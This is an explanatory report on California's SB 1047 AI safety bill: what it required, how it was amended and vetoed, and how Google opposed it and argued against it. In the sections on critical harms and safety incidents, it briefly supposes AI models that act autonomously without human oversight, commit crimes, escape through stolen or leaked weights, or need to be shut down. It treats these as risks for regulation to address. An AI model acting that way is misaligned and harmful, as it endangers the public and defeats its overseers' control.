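# Google's opposition to California's SB 1047 and its later positions on state AI laws

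## What was SB 1047, and what would it have required of Google?

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Google opposed the bill. It had a stake both as a developer of frontier models (general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable and most expensive to train of their time) and as a provider of computing power that other companies can rent to train their own.

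According to the news outlet LAist, Wiener said the bill was meant to write into law the safety testing that AI companies had already agreed to with President Biden and the leaders of other countries. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions between March and August. No senator voted against the bill in committee, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. Opposition grew in the Assembly, with one vote against in the Judiciary Committee on 2 July and three in Appropriations on 15 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's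 amendments 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and the page lists no vote to override the veto.

Some sources give different figures for the last two votes. Ghaffary (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 9 that evening, and the press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49 to 15. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, also from his office, gave the final Senate vote as 29 to 9, one aye short of the official count. Tallies taken before a roll call closes can miss late votes.

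### Which models fell under the bill

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power, priced at average cloud rates when training began. Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million.

This was a high bar in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the bill's computing threshold. The duties were therefore meant mostly for models that Google and its competitors had yet to build. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing threshold every year. Only the Legislature could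 have changed the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

The duties all turned on preventing "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of these:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
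- the same scale of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm counted only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. The bill also excluded harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

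### What Google would have had to do as a developer

The first duties applied before training started. Google would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm, explain how those tests addressed later modifications of the model, and say when Google would order a shutdown. Google would also have had to make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

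A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The Assembly committee emphasized this limit because open-source developers feared that the bill would require a kill switch in every model they used.

Before release, Google would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, Google could not have released the model. The same rules would have applied if Google used the model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

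Other duties would have continued for as long as the model was in use. From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked Google's compliance every year, and Google would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Google would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Safety incidents were events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

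SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks and took their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Workers could have reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, including one too small for the bill's other duties. Google would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who used it a monthly update.

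### Enforcement and penalties

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 and could have sued developers in civil court. The maximum civil penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $150 million, those maximums would have been $15 million and $45 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders.

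From 2026, the percentage penalty would have applied if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The August 2024 news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described this as a limit on all liability under the bill. But the final text attached no such condition to injunctions, so under the bill as written, a court could have ordered Google to follow its protocol before anyone was harmed.

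A court judging whether Google had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully Google had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill would have voided any clause in Google's terms of service that passed the liability on to customers.

### Google as a cloud provider

The bill would also have covered Google as a cloud provider. Its know-your-customer rule would have applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning machines on a fast data-centre network that are suitable for training AI and have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

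When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, Google would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and stated business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to check again each time the customer came back for a similar amount. Google would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. The penalties for breaking these rules were small for a company of Google's size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

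### Who counts as the developer: an example

Customers often adapt a large model through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Under the final text, a customer became a developer itself only if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Suppose Google trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $150 million. Two customers then fine-tune it, paying the same price for computing power as Google did.

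| Version of the model | Computing power used | Cost | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's original | 1.5 × 10^26 operations | $150 million | Google |
| First customer's version | 2 × 10^23 operations | $200,000 | Google |
| Second customer's version | 4 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | The second customer |

The second customer would have made a new covered model and taken on all the duties for it, while Google stayed responsible for the original. If that customer had rented its machines from Google, the know-your-customer rule would probably have applied to the rental too.

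At the prices in this example, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. A third customer who spent $12 million on fine-tuning would therefore pass the $10 million cost test but fail the computing test, and Google would still be the only developer. Summaries of the bill often mention only the dollar figure. The blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, for instance, put the line at $10 million of fine-tuning.

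Google's duties would have extended to "covered model derivatives", but the August wording can be read as including a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On that reading, the first customer's $200,000 adaptation is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The June version had no such cost condition and plainly made the original developer responsible for small adaptations. Courts would probably have reached the same result under the final bill, which required them to construe it liberally in line with its purposes. In any case, Google's protocol would have had to address the risks of later modification.

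The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee safety against every adaptation below the threshold. Its analysis noted that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) can begin to change a model's behaviour, whereas leaked figures put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion. The committee's remedy was to let the state revise the threshold as evidence came in.

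### What the amendments changed

Critics of SB 1047 often attacked an outdated version of the bill, so it matters which version each of them had read. The earliest version in this comparison is from March, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The June column follows the Assembly committee's analysis.

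| Subject | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost test | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuning threshold | None | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |
| Legal standard | Developer rules out hazardous capabilities, under penalty of perjury, or takes on further duties | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
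| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board approves the agency's rules |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Certificate from an accredited auditor from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026 |
| Civil penalty | 10 or 30 percent of development cost, excluding labour | Same as March | 10 or 30 percent of compute cost, after harm or an imminent threat |
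| Public price lists for models and computing power | Required | Required | Dropped |

In August, the bill's legal standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The earlier standard required a developer's protocol to give grounds for confidence that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new one applied to the developer's conduct rather than the result, and it was already familiar in California, where people were liable for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. A developer that had taken sensible precautions would have had a defence even if those precautions failed.

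The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' certifications and accredited their auditors. Developers would instead send compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. The news report on the amendments described them as concessions to industry critics, including Google, and said some reflected suggestions from Anthropic, another AI developer. But the amendments also made the bill stricter in one respect, by starting annual audits two years earlier than in the June version. The bill still included a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, with far fewer duties than the Division would have had.

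### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's coverage test. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He called for rules that were based on empirical evidence about AI systems and could keep pace with the technology.

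In his veto message, Newsom still supported some state regulation of AI. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

The bill's text supports some of this criticism. Whether the bill covered a model did not depend on how people used it, and a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train would have been exempt until the Legislature passed another law. The claim that the bill could not adapt is weaker, because the agency would have had to revise the computing thresholds every year based on technical developments and the scientific literature.

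In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener protested that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had raised none of these criticisms while there was still time to amend it. The first complaint has some merit, because covering smaller models would have meant regulating more companies, while basing regulation on how people use a model would have meant lighter rules for much of what Google's largest models do.

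## What did Google do to oppose the bill?

Google opposed SB 1047 through its own letters, trade associations (which member companies fund to lobby for them) and paid lobbying. The associations began opposing the bill in March 2024, a month after Wiener introduced it. Google did not register its own position until that summer, and it did not sign the later joint letters requesting a veto from Newsom.

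### The trade associations, March to June

Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, wrote to oppose the bill on 11 March. On 26 March CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a letter from a coalition of business groups. The coalition objected that developers would have to decide whether a model was safe before they began training it, and it wanted to leave the subject to the federal government. SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, published the coalition's next letter, sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May. Wiener had amended the bill by then, but the letter's opening objections were almost word for word the same.

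No AI company was yet on the official list of opponents in April. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the Californian news outlet's collection of the bill's committee analyses, shows that Senate staff recorded nine opponents that month, all business or industry groups. They included Chamber of Progress, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June. It allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, and everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), one opposition witness, from a small San Diego company that makes local weather forecasts, conceded that the bill would not cover the company's model but feared that rules for large models would hurt the smaller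 firms that build on them. The other, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber, called the committee's amendments the most substantial so far but said they did little about the coalition's main concerns, such as developers' liability for other people's misuse of a model.

TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) and others then registered their opposition in a sentence each. No Google representative spoke. Ari Kagan, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar safety measures at a summit in Seoul a month earlier. The committee approved the bill by eight votes to none.

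These groups' positions are imperfect evidence of what Google wanted. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Google belonged to TechNet. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta were also members, and Anthropic was noticeably friendlier to the bill than TechNet was. Google had at least a financial tie to CCIA, which it paid millions of dollars that summer, mostly for a different campaign. CalChamber's opposition is weaker evidence because it represents businesses of every kind.

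### Google's formal position and its letters

The California State Assembly's analysis for the 18 June hearing did not yet list Google among the registered opponents. Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which took up the bill on 2 July, listed Google under "oppose unless amended". This is a formal position in the California Legislature, and it means the opposition ends if the bill's author makes stated changes. Google therefore probably registered its position in the second half of June.

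The Judiciary staff listed TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber as outright opponents, so Google's formal position was milder than the associations'. It was also milder than IBM's. The table below compares it with the positions of other large developers, using the staff's list and Lovely's reporting.

| Company | Position in summer 2024 |
|---|---|
| IBM | Opposed |
| OpenAI | No public position at first, then opposed in August |
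| Google | Oppose unless amended |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral, with a preference for a national law |
| Anthropic | Support if amended |

Lovely nonetheless wrote that Google and Meta had taken "unusually strong positions" against the bill, while other companies asked for changes or spoke through their associations. That description fits the tone of Google's correspondence better than its formal position. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a CalMatters article published days before the Assembly Appropriations vote on 15 August, quoted a letter in which Google warned lawmakers that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop and deploy AI. In *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature* (Reuters, 28 August), Tong reported that Google, OpenAI and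 Meta had expressed their concerns in letters to Wiener.

These may be reports of the same Google letter. The Markup's article described Meta's correspondence both as a letter to lawmakers and as a letter that Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent to Wiener in June. Neither report gave a date or signatory for Google's correspondence. Only the passages quoted in the press are public, and the quoted letter can be dated only to before mid-August.

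The missing text matters because Google's position was "oppose unless amended." Without its list of demands, there is no way to check how many of them Wiener met in August, when he replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the Frontier Model Division. Google still did not support the bill afterwards, which suggests that the changes fell short of what it wanted, though it is unclear how far short.

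Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote lawmakers lengthy letters but said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup. Google declined to comment when CalMatters asked about those provisions.

### The requests for a veto

As the Assembly's final vote approached, the associations lobbied its members and the governor at the same time. On 23 August CCIA (2024) and its coalition partners sent Assembly members a floor alert urging them to vote no. In a separate statement that month from CCIA (2024), its state policy director, Khara Boender, called the bill's goals "well-intentioned, but poorly informed and ill-executed". At least four requests for a veto went to Newsom:

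- On 22 August, before the Assembly had voted, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), asked him to veto the bill if it passed.
- On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, a joint letter followed from eight groups. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) names NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Bay Area Council among them. In the text, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the groups called the bill's critical harms theoretical and the damage to California's economy real.
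- On 30 August SIIA and CTA (2024) wrote together, recommending that California leave the safety of frontier models to the federal AI Safety Institute.
- On 6 September CalChamber (2024) wrote on behalf of itself and 13 other organisations, including TechNet, CCIA and the National Venture Capital Association.

Google is not a named signatory of any of these letters, and its registered position was softer than the September letter. In that letter, CalChamber and its partners told Newsom that no amendment could have fixed the bill because its whole approach was wrong, although they were open to an executive order or a new bill the following year. Google had said, in effect, that amendments could end its opposition. It may have changed its mind by September, or it may have been content to let TechNet and CCIA take the harder line.

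### What Google spent on lobbying

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly figure ever in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). Most of the money went to a fight over journalism, although the quarter also included SB 1047's last votes and the veto.

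Two bills that year would have made large technology platforms pay towards the news. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 886 would have required them to pay a fee or negotiate with news outlets whose work they used. State Senator Steve Glazer estimated that his rival bill would raise $500 million a year. CalMatters (2024) found in Google's disclosure report that the company paid $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association during the quarter. Both groups ran television and social media advertisements against the journalism bills, and almost all of their own spending in those months went to advertising firms. In August Wicks dropped her bill in return for a deal under which Google would put $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms.

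Taking the two payments away from the total leaves about $950,000:

$10.7 million − $7 million − $2.75 million = $0.95 million

This was still more than three times Google's quarterly average of about $261,000 for the first half of 2024. But Google had spent as much as $1.3 million in earlier quarters. The amount was also close to the $918,000 that Amazon spent on lobbying in California in the same three months.

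Even the $950,000 is more than Google spent on direct lobbying against SB 1047 that quarter, probably much more. Google's disclosure for the quarter listed more than 30 bills, as well as the governor's office and several state agencies, and did not divide the spending between them. Some of the money presumably paid for direct lobbying on the journalism bills. KQED reported that Google was also among the companies that lobbied against a bill on discriminatory AI by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The $950,000 is only a rough ceiling, because CCIA also opposed SB 1047 and could have used a little of Google's $7 million for that.

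Low spending on lobbying would not prove that Google made little effort, either. Wiener told CalMatters that Google was a leading voice against SB 1047 but that inside the Capitol it seemed more focused on the journalism bills. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he said of its work on his own bill, which he described as mostly online and on social media. Wiener had no obvious reason to play down the opposition to his bill, so his account is good evidence that Google's lobbyists had other priorities that summer.

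Google's campaign donations are even weaker evidence. On 13 September, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, the company donated $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, but not to Newsom. The donations may have earned Google goodwill for later sessions, but they could not have changed the legislators' final votes on the bill, which were cast two weeks earlier.

### Employees who backed the bill

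Some Google staff disagreed with the company. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, arguing that existing law mostly covered reports of illegal activity and that many AI risks were not yet illegal. Shortly afterwards, Bauer-Kahan's privacy committee recommended wider whistleblower protections in SB 1047, and Wiener added them.

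Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that in September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and Meta publicly supported the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. They also thought their companies could feasibly test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place, which is mainly what SB 1047 would have required. The best-known signatory with a Google connection was Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups.

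Axios gave no separate figure for Google DeepMind, and the total includes both current and former staff. The statement is therefore evidence of dissent within the industry, but not of how common it was at Google. Former Google researchers were divided, and Fei-Fei Li, once chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, publicly opposed the bill.

### Google's response to the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, and Google emailed a statement to reporters the same day. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, the company thanked him "for helping California continue to lead in building responsible AI tools" and welcomed the chance to develop "appropriate safeguards" with federal officials and Newsom's AI initiative. OpenAI's statement that day named deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy as areas where it would work with state lawmakers. In the passages Axios quoted,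 Google named no area in which it would accept a state law.

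## What did Google argue, and how well do the arguments hold?

Google made three main arguments against SB 1047, but only one is public in the company's own words. In the letter that The Markup quoted, Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* paraphrased the other two, listing Google, OpenAI and Meta among opponents who wanted the federal government to set safety rules and thought the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI instead of the companies that develop it. Trade associations and members of Congress made all three arguments at greater length, and Google may not have agreed with every version.

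### Would the bill have made California a bad place for AI?

Google's warning covered both developing AI and offering it to customers, but moving development elsewhere would not have helped the company much. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to a critic in Congress, explains that the duties applied to developers that did business in California, wherever they trained their models. The California Legislature's final text fits this reading because it defines a developer by the size and cost of the training, without mentioning location. To avoid the bill's duties, Google would have had to give up its customers in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

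Wiener's argument is harder to make about deployment, because companies do sometimes withhold products from places whose rules they dislike. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, wrote in a letter that Meta had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Google could have tried the same in California, although that would have been a stranger choice for a company headquartered there. SB 1047 also restricted a developer's internal use of a covered model, so keeping the model from customers would not have ended Google's duties.

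Wiener and his supporters often answered the innovation argument by pointing to the $100 million threshold. This is a good reply to claims about start-ups, but not to Google, which was one of the few companies likely to train models above the threshold. For Google, the question was how much the duties would cost. Even the developer of a harmless covered model would have had to write a protocol, run tests, pay for a yearly audit and sign compliance statements. Wiener was therefore wrong to say, as ABC News reported, that if his critics really thought the risks were fake, "the bill should present no issue whatsoever". Still, compliance would probably have cost little compared with the more than $100 million spent on training. Google might have worried more about the uncertainty over what a court would accept as reasonable care.

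Some of the uncertainty that trade associations complained about was minor. In their joint veto letter, NetChoice and its partners argued that nobody could calculate the "average market price" of cloud computing, because large customers negotiate their own deals. But the bill only required developers to make a reasonable assessment, and the exact figure would have mattered only for a model close to the $100 million threshold. Google sells cloud computing, so it was better placed than most to estimate the price.

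The innovation argument is more convincing when applied to small companies that depend on large ones. Lofgren argued that start-ups have access to advanced models only because bigger companies release them openly, and that developers would stop doing so if they were liable for other people's misuse. Google has shared models this way before. In 2018 it released BERT, a language model that The Markup said helped lead to the system behind ChatGPT. SB 1047's thresholds would not have helped a start-up that lost access to a large model because Google or Meta decided not to publish it. How often this would have happened is unclear, since no model had reached the threshold in August 2024.

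Google's comparison with the rest of the world is harder to defend. The European Union had already adopted binding rules for general-purpose models, and the Assembly privacy committee's staff noted that the EU threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's. California would therefore have regulated fewer models than Europe. The duties also differed, so the thresholds alone do not show which place was less favourable, and Google's phrase could apply to both. But Google gives no reason in the quoted passage for ranking California so low.

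Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Google's prediction was never tested. Wiener often pointed out that people had also predicted companies would leave over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that they had stayed. This is a reason to doubt such warnings, but a privacy law is very different from one that makes developers liable for catastrophes. SB 53, the narrower law that Wiener wrote the year after the veto, is also a weak test. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that SB 53 does not make large developers liable for the harm their models cause.

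Even if Newsom had signed the bill, its effects would have been hard to measure. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open-source models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. But three of the top six open-source models already came from China, so foreign models could easily have overtaken American ones without the bill.

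### Should California have left the subject to Congress?

The federal argument can be a policy claim, that Congress should regulate frontier models, or a legal claim, that California has no power to do so. The legal claim was weak in 2024. Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a federal law on the subject, and Congress had passed none on the safety of frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published voluntary guidance, but SB 1047 required developers to consider it, so the two did not conflict. The bill also stated that it did not apply where federal law preempted it or where its rules strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

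Several opponents presented their objections as matters of policy. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress from California, wrote to the Assembly's Speaker that on this subject states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts". They added that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against preemption, so they did not generally object to the state setting its own rules. The business groups that asked Newsom for a veto in September were also open to a later California bill, and CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) suggested basing it on new federal safety standards. The groups are unlikely to have suggested this if they thought the state had no power to act.

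The policy case was better. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that AI crosses borders and that only the federal government can negotiate safety rules with other countries. They also warned that someone in another state could openly release a dangerous version of a model, and Californians would still get it over the internet. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. These are good reasons for a national law but weaker reasons to reject a state law in the meantime, because a California law could still have reached the leading American developers through their business in the state.

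Lofgren also thought the bill was premature. As the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, she wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She argued that the bill relied on guidance that did not exist yet, and that no standardised test could establish with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm. Wiener replied four days later that NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. He argued that if lawmakers waited until standards were completely clear, they would never legislate. He also doubted that Congress would act, writing that apart from its TikTok ban, it had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data".

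Both sides had a point about standards. Wiener conceded that NIST's guidance was not final, and the draft covered best practices rather than providing a standardised test. But the bill did not require certainty or prescribe a particular test, and a court applying its reasonable care standard could have taken the limits of the science into account.

On Congress, the evidence from 2024 favoured Wiener. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on regulating AI until after that year's elections. The California Chamber of Commerce coalition's *Floor Alert* said the federal government was acting, but its main evidence was the non-binding NIST draft. That draft came out of an executive order by President Biden, which the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal. Lofgren was still optimistic when Newsom vetoed the bill, saying in House Science Committee Democrats'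 *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance".

Lovely pointed out that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties are relevant, but they do not make her arguments wrong. Wiener told Lovely that he, too, would have preferred a strong federal law. The disagreement was about whether California should wait for one, so the strength of Google's federal argument depended on how likely Congress was to act soon.

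### Should the law have targeted misuse instead?

CalChamber and its partners illustrated the argument about misuse in a floor alert, which compared a model's developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever use the engine to build a dangerous car, and who is automatically liable if somebody does. They added that a third party could fine-tune a model on data about biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had never used.

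The engine comparison misdescribes the bill. SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and the Attorney General would have had to show that a developer had broken one of the bill's rules to hold it liable. The definition of critical harm also excluded cases where someone combined a model with other software and the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause the harm. Under these rules, the maker of a sound engine would have had a good defence if someone put the engine in a badly built car.

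The fine-tuning example is stronger. Suppose Google released a model's weights and a terrorist group retrained the model to help design a pathogen. A court could have found that the release materially enabled the attack, and the case would have depended on how much care Google had taken, including whether it had tested what fine-tuning could do. So the bill did make developers responsible for some misuse by other people. The coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out such misuse. The bill's text implies that it could, since it banned release only when the risk was unreasonable, but nobody could have known in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

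A law aimed only at misuse would also have had gaps. Criminal law already applied to people who used AI to attack others, and SB 1047 did not shield the attackers. But punishment comes too late for the victims of a mass-casualty attack, and the attacker may be out of reach. The bill also covered models that cause deaths or serious damage while acting with little human oversight. In such a case there may be no misuser to punish, and the developer may be best placed to take precautions.

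Opponents also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Lofgren called this a kill switch and predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". Wiener replied that the requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's possession. This answers the objection for open-source models, but not for models that Google runs on its own servers for paying customers. At the June hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber objected that a shutdown could extend to harmless products built on a model.

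This objection was fair, but the bill's final text partly addressed it. Developers would have set the shutdown conditions in their own protocols and would have had to consider whether switching off a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Google can already switch off models on its own servers, so the bill would have changed little for customers who depend on them.

The floor alert's criticism of the cloud rules relied partly on old wording. It quoted a duty to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model and referred to a shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The June amendments had already changed "deploy" to "train" and removed the reference to an emergency. The coalition's underlying worry was that customers would leave American cloud providers to protect their privacy, and losing them could have affected Google's business. But the checks applied only to customers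 who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

The August amendments met some of the objections about liability. Wiener adopted the reasonable care standard, narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue, and removed the penalty of perjury. The perjury rule had led more than 130 start-up founders to sign a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning helped Google's customers more than Google, because it did not clearly free the original developer from responsibility for adaptations that cost less.

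After the August amendments, a developer could still be liable when someone else misused its model, and coverage still depended on a model's size and cost rather than its use. Wiener would have had to write a different kind of bill to satisfy opponents who rejected any regulation of developers.

### Had Google already promised to do what the bill required?

Supporters of SB 1047 accused Google and other large developers of opposing legal requirements to do what they had already promised. Google made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023 and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wiener wrote to Lofgren that his bill mainly required the largest AI labs to carry out safety evaluations "that they have repeatedly committed to perform". The Assembly privacy committee's staff also thought the required risk assessments broadly matched what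 developers claimed to do already. Wiener later used the same argument for SB 53, and a press release on the California State Senate website named Google among the companies whose commitments that bill would write into law.

Three of Google's promises have close counterparts in SB 1047:

| Google's promise | Matching duty in SB 1047 | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with independent experts (White House) | Assess whether a model could cause critical harm before using or releasing it | Test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests |
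| Invest in security to protect unreleased model weights (White House) | Protect the model against theft and misuse before training begins | A report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of a theft that raised the risk of critical harm |
| Not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep severe risks below set thresholds (Seoul) | Not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court's judgement of whether the risk was unreasonable |

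The overlap is large, but the voluntary commitments left Google much more freedom. In Seoul, companies agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have found Google's threshold too high. Neither set of commitments gave the Attorney General a right to sue or required an annual independent audit. A company could therefore have made its promises in good faith and still opposed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, also thought liability was the real issue, but had no sympathy for the companies. Gandhi told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech" and that the bill would hold AI developers to the same standards as the makers of most other products.

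At the June hearing, Wiener said he did not want to rely on promises because, even if every company intended to keep its word, nobody knew who would run it in five years or what profit pressures it would face. Ari Kagan, speaking for another sponsor, added that voluntary commitments put responsible companies at a disadvantage to less careful rivals. Kagan's argument should have appealed to Google if it meant to keep its promises, because a law would have imposed similar costs on its largest competitors. Lovely wrote that companies' compliance with their voluntary commitments had been "less than perfect", but gave no example involving Google.

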